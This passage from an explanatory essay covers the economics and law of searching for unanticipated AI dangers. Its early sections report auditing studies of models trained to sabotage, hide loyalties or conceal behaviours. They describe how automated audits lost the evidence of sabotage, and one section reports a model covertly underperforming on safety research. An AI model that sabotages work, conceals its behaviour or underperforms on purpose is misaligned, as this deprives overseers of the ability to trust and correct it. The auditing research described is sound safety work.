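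| Anthropic's release audit, automated part only | Flagged 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| The same audit with a human reviewer | Identified all 3, and cleared 2 harmless models |

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports the first three results. The investigator tended to stick to its early ideas, and pooling many attempts partly overcame this. The conversational agent produced many suspicious transcripts that people had to read. It also found a behaviour nobody had planted, in which Claude 4 models drift into a state of "spiritual bliss" in some long conversations. This behaviour is strange rather than obviously dangerous, but a search limited to a fixed list would miss discoveries of this kind.

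*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) supplied the 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The agent could submit ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right, a generous standard. The best tool gave the agent a varied set of prompts written by another model. This tool worked over 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. It helped much less on models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger concealment training.

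Sheshadri and colleagues also tried giving the agent conversations from Petri, an automated auditor that expands short instructions into long tests. This slightly lowered the agent's overall success rate, from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. But the agent identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while its result for a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Because the two versions miss different things, adding the one that is worse on average still improves the search. If runs were independent, running the plain agent twice would catch the deferential models 46 per cent of the time, while running each version once would catch them 74 per cent of the time and still catch the animal welfare behaviour 97 per cent of the time.

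Petri's standard instructions mostly describe high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, so running it more often does not broaden the search much unless someone adds instructions that cover other situations.

The three saboteurs appear in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had trained them to damage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for five models. Summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when the system averaged the scores and wrote its overall reports. An automated search can therefore find a danger and still fail to report it. The human auditor, who had two hours, found the sabotage by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

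Faults that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether tools that help with planted behaviours work equally well on natural ones. Conversations run by an automated auditor also look artificial. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code, which raised its score for passing as real use from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. But in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), supplying a codebase sometimes made the auditor less likely to bring out the behaviour it was looking for. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. This may limit how far companies can hand the search to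 AI.

### What real use reveals

Researchers can also study real conversations instead of artificial ones. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic researchers had a model identify the values Claude expressed in about 308,000 conversations, without giving it a fixed list, and found 3,307 values. Rare groups included dominance and amorality, which Anthropic had tried to train out. These probably came from users who had bypassed its safeguards, so the open-ended search also revealed a possible way to detect such users.

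*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users appeared to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them. Users rated the more worrying conversations higher than average, so a company relying on ratings would tend to miss the problem, as OpenAI did with flattery. The researchers could see only the conversations, not their later effects on users.

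Incident databases cover what happens after a conversation by collecting reports of actual harm. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. The total includes repeats of familiar problems such as deepfakes, so it does not measure how many new risks the database revealed. The increase may also reflect more use of AI or more press attention. Ziosi and colleagues note that these databases lack a common format, which makes their records hard to combine. Because they collect reports of actual harm, they can record a danger only after it has hurt somebody.

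### Waste, false alarms and known dangers

A critic can accept all these discoveries and still think the money would do more good elsewhere. Developers have not solved the dangers they already know about, and looking for new ones takes time away from work such as protecting against cyberattacks. Open-ended searches also produce false alarms. Suppose a search finds 1,000 odd patterns, of which 10 are real dangers. A reviewer who recognises 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 will raise 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones.

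False alarms do most damage when people act on them without checking. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor came across a clearly misleading report from a harmless model, looked for more evidence and found none. An odd pattern should prompt a second, directed test on fresh data. Checking first also keeps costs down. The ozone research began with a few hundred pounds and a spare berth on a ship, and the large sums came only after Molina and Rowland described a mechanism that others could check.

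The objection about known dangers would be decisive if each extra pound spent on them did as much good as the last. Usually it does less, because testers find the common faults first. Suppose the harm that directed testing prevents is a√x, where x is the money spent on it and a is its productivity, so that four times the money prevents twice the harm. Suppose broad inquiry prevents b√y in the same way. For a fixed budget, the total is greatest when the last pound does equal good in both, which means

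y/x = b²/a²

If broad inquiry is a third as productive as directed testing (b = a/3), it should get a tenth of the budget. Spending everything on directed testing would prevent about 5 per cent less harm than this split. If the two are equally productive, each should get half, and leaving out broad inquiry would prevent 29 per cent less harm.

So even a fairly poor method of search can be worth some funding, though the loss from ignoring it may be small. This result depends on the assumed square roots, which guarantee that the best share is never zero. If a broad programme needs several disciplines and ten years of records before it finds anything, a small budget could be entirely wasted. But the formula may also undervalue broad search, because it treats broad and directed search as separate, when a discovery from broad search can become a directed test for every later model.

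The existing studies do not measure the critical number, b. They can give success rates for planted faults because whoever planted them knows how many there are. For natural faults, researchers would need to record the cost of every open-ended project, including those that found nothing, and whether anyone had already described the faults that were found. A company could also run a direct comparison before its next release by giving two sets of teams the same model, money and time, but giving only one set its list of known dangers. A year later, it could count the serious faults that had emerged in use and check which teams had found them.

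## What the research is worth to the company that pays for it

A search for dangers that nobody has described can be well worth its cost to society and still lose money for the company that runs it. Whether it does depends on appropriability, the share of a discovery's value that whoever paid for it can keep. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow worked out much of the theory around 1960. They wrote about inventions, but their argument applies even more strongly to discoveries of danger.

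### Why a danger earns less than an improvement

Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that companies spend too little on research of every kind. Nobody can fully predict the results, so cautious firms hold back. The inventor can keep only part of the value, because using an idea tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Sharing information also costs almost nothing, so any price that rewards the inventor excludes people who could have used it. Nelson made a similar case about basic science in 1959, and still agreed with most of it in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006). According to Lumen Learning's *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation*, studies have found that original inventors receive a third to a half of the total benefit.

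If an AI company finds a way to make its model faster, it can keep the method secret and still profit, because customers will notice the speed and pay for it. Customers won't notice if the company quietly repairs a hidden fault they never knew about. To get credit for the repair, the company has to publish the finding and admit that its earlier products may have had the fault. Rivals can then make the same repair without paying for the research.

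The company could try to sell the finding to its rivals instead, but as Arrow pointed out, buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Software companies partly avoid this problem by setting a reward in advance for each type of security hole, but an unanticipated danger would not fit any type that has a reward.

Arrow expected the problem to be worst for basic research, which mainly serves as an input to other research. Broad inquiry often produces results of this kind. For example, Lovelock's measurements of CFCs became valuable only after Molina and Rowland worked out the chemistry, and no market would have paid Lovelock for his part. Patents would not be a good answer either, because a patent on a safety discovery could force rivals to pay before they made their own products safe.

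Much of the harm may fall on people outside the company, so preventing it saves the company little. Finding a danger may also cost the company money by forcing it to postpone a release, whereas successful product research gives it something to sell.

### A search with invented figures

Suppose a search costs $10 million and has a 0.02 chance of finding a real danger. If the company releases the model without finding the danger, it will cause $2 billion of harm. Fixing it first would delay the release at a cost of $100 million. All these figures are invented. In millions of dollars, society's expected gain before paying for the search is

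0.02 × (2,000 − 100) = 38

The search costs 10, so society comes out $28 million ahead. Now suppose the company bears only 5 per cent of the harm, through lost customers, lawsuits and so on. Its own expected gain is

0.02 × (0.05 × 2,000 − 100) = 0

and it loses the whole $10 million. To break even, it would have to bear a share s of the harm such that 0.02 × (2,000s − 100) = 10, which gives s = 0.30, or 30 per cent.

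More generally, if C is the cost of the search, p the chance of success, D the cost of delay and H the harm prevented, the break-even share is

s = (D + C/p)/H

The average cost of one discovery is C/p, which here is $500 million. That is five times the cost of the delay, so the low chance of success matters more than the delay.

| Change to the example | Share of harm at which the company breaks even | Society's net gain |
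|---|---|---|
| None | 30 per cent | $28 million |
| The search costs $2 million | 10 per cent | $36 million |
| The chance of success is 0.10 | 10 per cent | $180 million |
| The chance of success is 0.005 | More than 100 per cent | Loss of $0.5 million |
| The delay costs $1 billion | 75 per cent | $10 million |
| The harm is $10 billion | 6 per cent | $188 million |
| Quick repair after release would prevent all but $500 million of the harm anyway | More than 100 per cent | Loss of $2 million |

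In two of these cases the company is right not to search, because the search would cost more than it saved even if the company bore all the harm. One of them is an argument for monitoring and quick repair instead. The example also assumes that the fix works completely and that the harm is certain without it. If either assumption is false, the search is worth less to everyone.

If the company bore 5 per cent of the harm, it would break even on the repair alone, because the repair would save it $100 million in harm and lose it $100 million through delay. So a company that bears between 5 and 30 per cent of the harm would fix a danger somebody else had found, but would not pay to look for it. Outside researchers could do a lot of good in that range. Below 5 per cent, a company that cared only about money would not make the repair even if it got the finding free. Something else, such as legal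 liability, would have to raise its share of the harm.

A real delay could easily cost more than $100 million. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. Older models stay on sale during a delay, but losing even 2 per cent of sales for a month would cost Anthropic over $100 million. Some of those sales would go to a rival, so society would lose less than Anthropic would.

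A company with $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, can easily afford the search. It can also bear the risk that one search will find nothing. Arrow pointed out that a large corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurer, and a hundred searches like this one would have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. But if each search loses money on average, running a hundred only makes the loss more predictable.

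Sharing the cost would help more. If five companies' models had the same fault and they split the $10 million equally, each would break even if it bore 10 per cent of the harm from its own model, instead of 30 per cent. If they also delayed together, and the delay cost them nothing because none lost customers to the others, the figure would fall to 5 per cent. Each company would still do best if the other four paid.

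The least realistic number in the example is the 0.02. Nelson came to think that he and Arrow had missed the problem with treating this sort of uncertainty as a tidy set of probabilities. In many cases, he wrote, the people developing a technology "did not even imagine the path that actually unfolded". A manager who wants money for broad inquiry therefore has no good estimate to put in the request. Arrow suggested that a buyer of information might use the average value of similar past information, but a company that has done little broad inquiry has no such average.

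### When rivalry makes companies less careful

How much a company loses by delaying depends on how close its competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

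Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the enmity between the two teams is halved, they take full precautions. Five bitter rivals also take full precautions if µ is 5 or more, which means that differences in skill affect the result much more than cutting corners can. Rivalry therefore does not always reduce safety, but it does when the teams are closely matched, carelessness saves a lot of time, and losing is nearly as bad as a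 disaster.

Information can make disaster more likely. In the two-team example, the chance rises from a half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also considered their opponent's earlier choices, so one player's caution may encourage the other's. The experiment was a simplified game, and executives with billions of dollars at stake may act differently.

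Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams know exactly how much risk each cut in safety precautions adds. But teams don't know this for dangers they haven't anticipated. Broad inquiry may therefore be among the first things a hurried company drops, because dropping it doesn't change the company's own estimate of the risk.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster destroys everything the teams value. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds an externality, in which each company counts the danger that its speed creates for itself but not for the others. In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, the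 contest for customers explains about 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing, and the externality explains the rest. If the chance is 25 per cent, the contest explains 44 per cent.

These are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months from a scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race that fast. The model also holds safety effort fixed, so it shows how much time for safety research a race might use up, not how companies would spend that time. In the model, one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale filing as a statement that it will not slow down alone.

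Fear of a shared disaster could hold companies back without any rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied two firms that would both lose all their future profits in a disaster. The firms race if the danger is low and restrain themselves if it is high. In between, either outcome can last. Suppose profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms raced and by 10 per cent if they kept pace with progress in safety. Restraint then makes both better off once the risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 10 per cent a year. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their latest models from each other.

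But the two firms know how large the danger is. Real companies will treat an undiscovered danger as small, and race. Evidence of the danger might persuade all of them to slow down, which would make the evidence very valuable to the industry. Each company would still prefer that somebody else pay for it.

### The commercial case for looking

A defender of the companies would say that 5 per cent is far too low a guess at the share of the harm they bear. A bad enough failure could drive away most of a company's customers. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists other ways such a failure could hurt investors, including lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and slower deployments.

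Business customers have their own reasons to pay for safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The error hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay more for a safer model, which gives the model's provider a reason to improve it even if nobody blames the provider. In Tsoy's model, rival agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit, because each hopes to win customers from the others. Competition makes products safer here because the agencies compete on errors that cost them money, whereas in the race models it makes them less safe because the teams compete on time.

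However, the provider may invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fee and keeps only part of the value it creates. Suppose that quadrupling its safety training doubles the benefit, and that the agencies pay by subscription and do some safety training of their own. A provider that keeps half the value then invests only about a quarter of what would be best for the industry.

Safety work can also improve the product. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method became a standard part of making chatbots. Nelson describes a similar case at Bell Laboratories, where William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but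 not in the way they had predicted. Shockley's attempt to explain it led to new physics and a Nobel Prize. Investigating why a model behaves oddly could likewise improve its safety or increase its sales.

Finally, good researchers can choose where they work, and many of them care about safety or want the freedom to follow up strange results. A company that gives them that freedom may find it easier to hire and keep them.

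Most of these rewards are weaker for unknown faults. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents become rarer in a predictable way as a company adds training data. That assumption suits toxic language or bad advice, which developers know how to recognise and train against, but not a fault that nobody has thought to cover in the data.

Neglecting safety damages a company's reputation only if others find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which a team that ignores safety earns nothing if it is exposed. If ignoring safety brought in 20 per cent more revenue, it would be profitable as long as the chance of exposure was below about 17 per cent. A company that skips a well-known test runs a real risk of exposure, because a journalist can ask for the result. The risk is lower for a company that never looks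 for dangers nobody has described yet, because nobody can name the test it should have run.

Customers may also keep trusting a product after it gets worse. *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (O'Reilly, 2024) reports that Amazon shoppers kept clicking on results near the top of the page after advertisements had replaced better products there. The most-clicked advertised products were on average 17 per cent more expensive and ranked 33 per cent lower by Amazon's measures. Amazon says the research overstates what limited data show. If the finding is right, shoppers missed a fall in quality that they could have noticed by scrolling down, so customers are unlikely to reward a company for removing a fault they cannot see.

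Recruitment is a partial exception, because a researcher can value the freedom to look for dangers whether or not the search finds any. Product improvement is another, because research can turn out to be useful even if nobody knew in advance about the danger it uncovers. Both give companies some reason to pay for broad inquiry. But the product benefit comes only from discoveries that help sales, and a company can attract researchers with a fairly small programme.

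### How customers and investors have responded

Anthropic is the best test so far, because safety is central to its brand. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for public release. Fortune (2026) called this unusual for a company preparing to sell shares, but said it could benefit the company in the long run. By September Anthropic had released Mythos and another model, Fable, with safeguards, and customers were complaining that the models refused too many requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company was trying to relax some of the safeguards. Anthropic had also required business customers to let it store their data for safety monitoring, but it then introduced a system that did not require this storage. Mowshowitz lists data retention, strong competition and some unpopular models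 among the company's troubles in the third quarter.

These customers objected to wasted time and lost privacy, but they may still have valued safety. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent in that disappointing quarter. But customers also buy its models because they are good at writing code, so the growth does not show what they would pay for safety alone. The safeguards also targeted known dangers, such as cyberattacks. A better test would offer corporate buyers two otherwise identical models and tell them that one supplier had recently publicly reported an unexpected fault in its own model. The buyers might trust that supplier more, or they might avoid the model with the known fault.

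The evidence on investors is thinner. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. After the sale its founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Outside shareholders could therefore do little to stop Anthropic from paying for research that loses money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal status could lead some investors to value the shares less. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, as one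 would expect if its managers thought investors would dislike those costs.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to warn investors, so it concentrates on the harm that would reach them, which could be a small part of the total in a very large disaster. Nolan quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If such an incident did $2 trillion of damage and Anthropic paid out all of its $131 billion, it would cover less than 7 per cent of the damage.

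## When the law rewards not knowing

Lawsuits can make a company pay for more of the harm its products cause, which should give it more reason to look for hidden dangers. But they also let victims' lawyers demand the company's internal records, so a study meant to prevent harm may become evidence that the company knew of the danger. Whether liability encourages research depends largely on how courts treat a company that did not know of a danger.

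### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses how such rules affect a company's decision whether to learn about a risk before choosing its precautions.

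An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose a product has an even chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do $100 million of harm unless the company adds a $60 million safeguard. Without a test, the safeguard is not worth adding, because it would prevent only $50 million of expected harm. With a test, the company can add the safeguard only if the product is dangerous, at an average cost of $30 million. The test therefore saves society $20 million on average, before counting the cost of the test.

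| Rule | Company's expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Negligence, judged by what the company knew | Nothing | $30 million | Minus $30 million |
| Negligence, judged by what the company should have found out | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |

If the court considers only what the company knew, selling an untested product without a safeguard was reasonable, and the company owes nothing. Once the company learns that the product is dangerous, it has to pay for the safeguard, so it would pay up to $30 million not to find out.

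Shavell's general result is similar. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule. Judging a company by what it should have found out works well when the test it skipped is well known. For an unanticipated risk, though, the court would have to decide that the company should have asked a question nobody had yet thought of.

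Strict liability avoids this difficulty because the court does not have to judge the company's research. But it works only if the company can pay for the whole harm, and no AI company could do that after a very large disaster.

Insurance can also make ignorance attractive. Suppose the safeguard costs $90 million, and an insurer charges a company that hasn't tested $50 million to cover its expected liability. If the company tests, it has an even chance of paying nothing or $90 million, an average of $45 million. The test saves money on average, but a cautious company might prefer to pay a certain $50 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, for this reason, information can be worth less than nothing to an insured company under either rule. The effect should be weaker for the largest AI companies, which can absorb a $90 million loss.

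### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) argues that if the law tries to prevent concealment by forcing companies to publish what they know about their products' risks, companies may choose to learn less about those risks.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Buyers will pay $100 if the seller shows it is safe and $40 if they learn it is unsafe. If they are sure nobody has tested it, they will pay the average, $70. If they think the seller may be hiding a bad result, they will pay only $60.

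Suppose buyers expect 50 of every 100 sellers to test. Of those 50, 25 find that their product is safe and announce it, and 25 find that it is unsafe and keep quiet. The 50 sellers who did not test are also silent, and half of their products are safe. So buyers can infer that 25 of the 75 silent sellers have a safe product, and that the 75 products are worth $60 on average.

| Disclosure rule | Revenue without a test | After a good result | After a bad result | Average after testing |
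|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | $60 | $100 | $60, by staying silent | $80 |
| Mandatory | $70 | $100 | $40 | $70 |

When disclosure is voluntary, testing raises expected revenue by $20, so a seller will pay up to that much for a test. When disclosure is mandatory, expected revenue is $70 with or without a test, so paying for one loses money. Sellers may therefore not test, leaving buyers with no results even though they are entitled to see all of them.

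The example assumes that the odds are even, that the seller is not liable for harm, and that it cannot fix the product. The answer changes if the seller can make an unsafe product safe for $20. A seller that tests then earns $100 half the time and $80, after the repair, the other half, for an average of $90. Every seller who finds a fault repairs it and has nothing to hide, so buyers pay $70 for an untested product under either rule. Testing therefore gains the seller an average of $20 whether or not disclosure is compulsory. AI companies can often repair a fault, so a duty to disclose may discourage them less than it discourages sellers who cannot. It would still discourage research into faults that are expensive to repair, or that seem to disappear and then return under narrower conditions, as emergent misalignment can.

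In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, a seller also has some reason to test under mandatory disclosure, because it can adjust its price to the result. Suppose 100 buyers value a safe product at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the product costs nothing to make. If buyers know it is safe, the best price is $50, which brings in $2,500. If they expect $40 of harm, the best price is $30, which brings in $900. If the product is untested and buyers expect $20 of harm, the best price is $40, which brings in $1,600. When the two test results are equally likely, revenue after testing averages $1,700, so the test is worth $100 to the seller even though it must publish the result.

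Either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Sellers test more when disclosure is voluntary, but they hide the bad results. If they must publish every result, they test less. Under strict liability, the choice of rule makes no difference in the model, because buyers who expect full compensation do not mind the risk and sellers therefore have no reason to hide it.

Each seller in the model is a monopolist, so no competitor can benefit from its tests. AI companies compete, and their AI systems can share faults, so their reasons to test are weaker than the model implies. The model also places all the harm on buyers. If the harm falls on other people, test results, good or bad, affect the price less.

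### Chemicals that nobody tested

A victim usually has to prove what caused the injury. This is hard with toxic chemicals, because a cancer may appear decades after exposure and have several possible causes. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that this burden makes ignorance the rational choice for manufacturers. A manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability, because victims and government programmes are unlikely to do the research. Doing it may give victims the evidence they lack, and even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect the manufacturer from lawsuits.

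In an invented example, a chemical will do $100 million of harm, and withdrawing it would cost its maker $40 million. Victims have a 5 per cent chance of proving their case without the maker's research and a 60 per cent chance with it. If the maker never does the research, it expects to pay $5 million. If it does, it can keep selling and expect to pay $60 million, or withdraw the chemical and lose $40 million. Withdrawal leaves society $60 million better off, but the maker loses $35 million more than if it had never done the research. Avoiding the research is profitable unless victims have at least a 40 per cent chance of proving their case without it.

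Wagner's argument applies less to injuries that appear straight after exposure, or to rare diseases that doctors can trace to one substance, because victims can prove the cause more easily. Wagner also distinguishes preventable ignorance from questions that science cannot answer in practice. In one calculation that Wagner quotes, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in no more than one animal in a million would take three million exposed animals, as the rule of three implies, and three million unexposed animals for comparison. A court could not reasonably blame a company for omitting that experiment.

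Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce, and partly blames the courts. In 1984 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had sampled substances of each kind to estimate how many had no toxicity information it could find.

| Kind of substance | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25 per cent |
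| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 38 per cent |
| Food additives | 46 per cent |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56 per cent |
| Industrial chemicals made in amounts of at least a million pounds a year | 78 per cent |

These estimates support Wagner's description of how little companies tested, but they support the explanation less well. Drug makers also face lawsuits, but they tested far more because the law required tests before sale. Makers of most industrial chemicals had no such duty, and they may have skipped tests because customers would not pay for them, regardless of the liability rules. Wagner acknowledged that nobody appeared to have measured how those rules affect testing for latent harms.

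In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked for public test results on about 2,900 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found no results from any of the basic screening tests for 43 per cent of them, and a full set for only 7 per cent. The EPA estimated that a full set would cost about $200,000 per chemical, so expense alone can hardly explain the gap. The 43 per cent is far below the council's 78 per cent, but this does not show that testing had improved, because the two bodies counted different chemicals and tests.

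Both figures depend on what outsiders could find. When the EPA and the chemical industry started a voluntary programme to fill the gaps in testing, companies offered data on more than 2,000 chemicals, much of it from studies they already had. Some of what looked like ignorance was therefore undisclosed knowledge, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Getting this data took no change in the courts' rules, because the EPA had published a count of the missing tests and could threaten to order them. The EPA could do so only because there was a standard list of tests, and no such list exists for dangers nobody has described.

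### Harm that nobody could have known about

Some risks cannot be known until a product has hurt its first users. The economic analysis of liability focuses on how it changes people's decisions, so in *Liability for Unknown Risks*, Faure, Visscher and Weber ask how it can affect someone who does not know of the risk when deciding. One possible answer is that liability can still influence how soon a company finds out about the risk.

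In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee (2026) finds that liability can lead a seller to test too much or too little. A seller that is strictly liable and pays damages equal to the harm has a reason to test too much, in secret. If it discovers a danger early, it can drop the product or try to fix it before the public notices the harm. That protects later customers but can deprive the first victims of compensation, so the seller gains more from the test than society does. The seller also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result.

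An AI company could be under both pressures. It can change a model for every user overnight, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of ChatGPT, and users who had encountered a fault might never learn why it disappeared. It also employs many people who care about safety and might leak what they know. Lee's analysis does not show which pressure is stronger for AI companies.

Lee finds that punitive damages could correct both distortions, but courts would have to tailor them to the circumstances. Giving the seller immunity for unknowable harm would be simpler, because the seller would then have no damages to avoid by testing in secret or not testing. The European defence for defects that the knowledge of the time could not reveal works similarly. But courts would have to distinguish harm that nobody could have known about from harm that the company had not looked for. If they confused the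 two, immunity would reward the ignorance that Wagner describes.

### Meta's research on its own users

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, studied whether its products hurt people, and the research became evidence against it. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. The figure came from girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Meta replied that for 11 of the 12 problems studied, including loneliness and anxiety, teenage girls who had the problem more often said Instagram helped than hurt. Body image was the exception. The surveys recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram, so they could not establish its effects.

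Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned at the time that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach others that it was safer not to look. He was defending his company, but Wagner had made much the same argument about chemical makers.

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in its virtual reality products. They and other whistle-blowers alleged that lawyers began screening sensitive studies after the 2021 leak, and sometimes blocked them or had results removed. Meta called this a false narrative built on selected documents. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety and wellbeing.

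In a court filing that November, lawyers for school districts and others suing Meta alleged that the company had dropped a 2020 study, Project Mercury, after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. The participants knew they had given up Facebook, so their expectations could have affected their answers. But a company that wanted to know the truth could have designed a better study.

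When their case against Meta went to trial in August 2026, lawyers for 29 states accused the company of covering up research showing that Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Jurors heard about an internal document that described teenagers as "hooked" (The Irish Times, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry (Law360, *'Profits Won'*).

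Meta then agreed to pay about $17 billion and add protections for children, which ended the trial before a verdict. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the settlement covered 47 states. The payment was about 8 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. More documents from the litigation became public in October. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, they show that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study effects on teenagers' health and set a goal of getting academics to disavow Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health.

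If the allegations are true, Meta concealed some risks and neglected others. The settlement left the allegations unproved, and the underlying science is still in dispute. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argued that earlier verdicts against Meta and YouTube relied on a claim about addiction that experts reject. If that criticism is right, a jury could mistake a tentative finding in an internal study for an established one, and companies would have good reason to fear keeping such studies.

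An executive at another company could conclude that Meta paid because it did the research, or that it paid because it hid the results and kept the product largely as it was. To tell which is right, one would have to check whether rivals that had studied their users less also paid less than Meta for similar harm. The alleged screening by lawyers began after the leak, which fits Zuckerberg's warning. The 180 studies suggest that Meta kept doing research, although the number does not show what the researchers were free to ask or publish.

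### AI companies under investigation

AI companies now face similar actions. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. The ten claims include negligence and product liability, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls the attempt to treat ChatGPT as a product the most consequential part. Some product liability claims do not require proof that the maker was careless, so a win for Florida on this point would move AI closer to strict liability. But claims about design and warnings often still depend on what the maker could have known.

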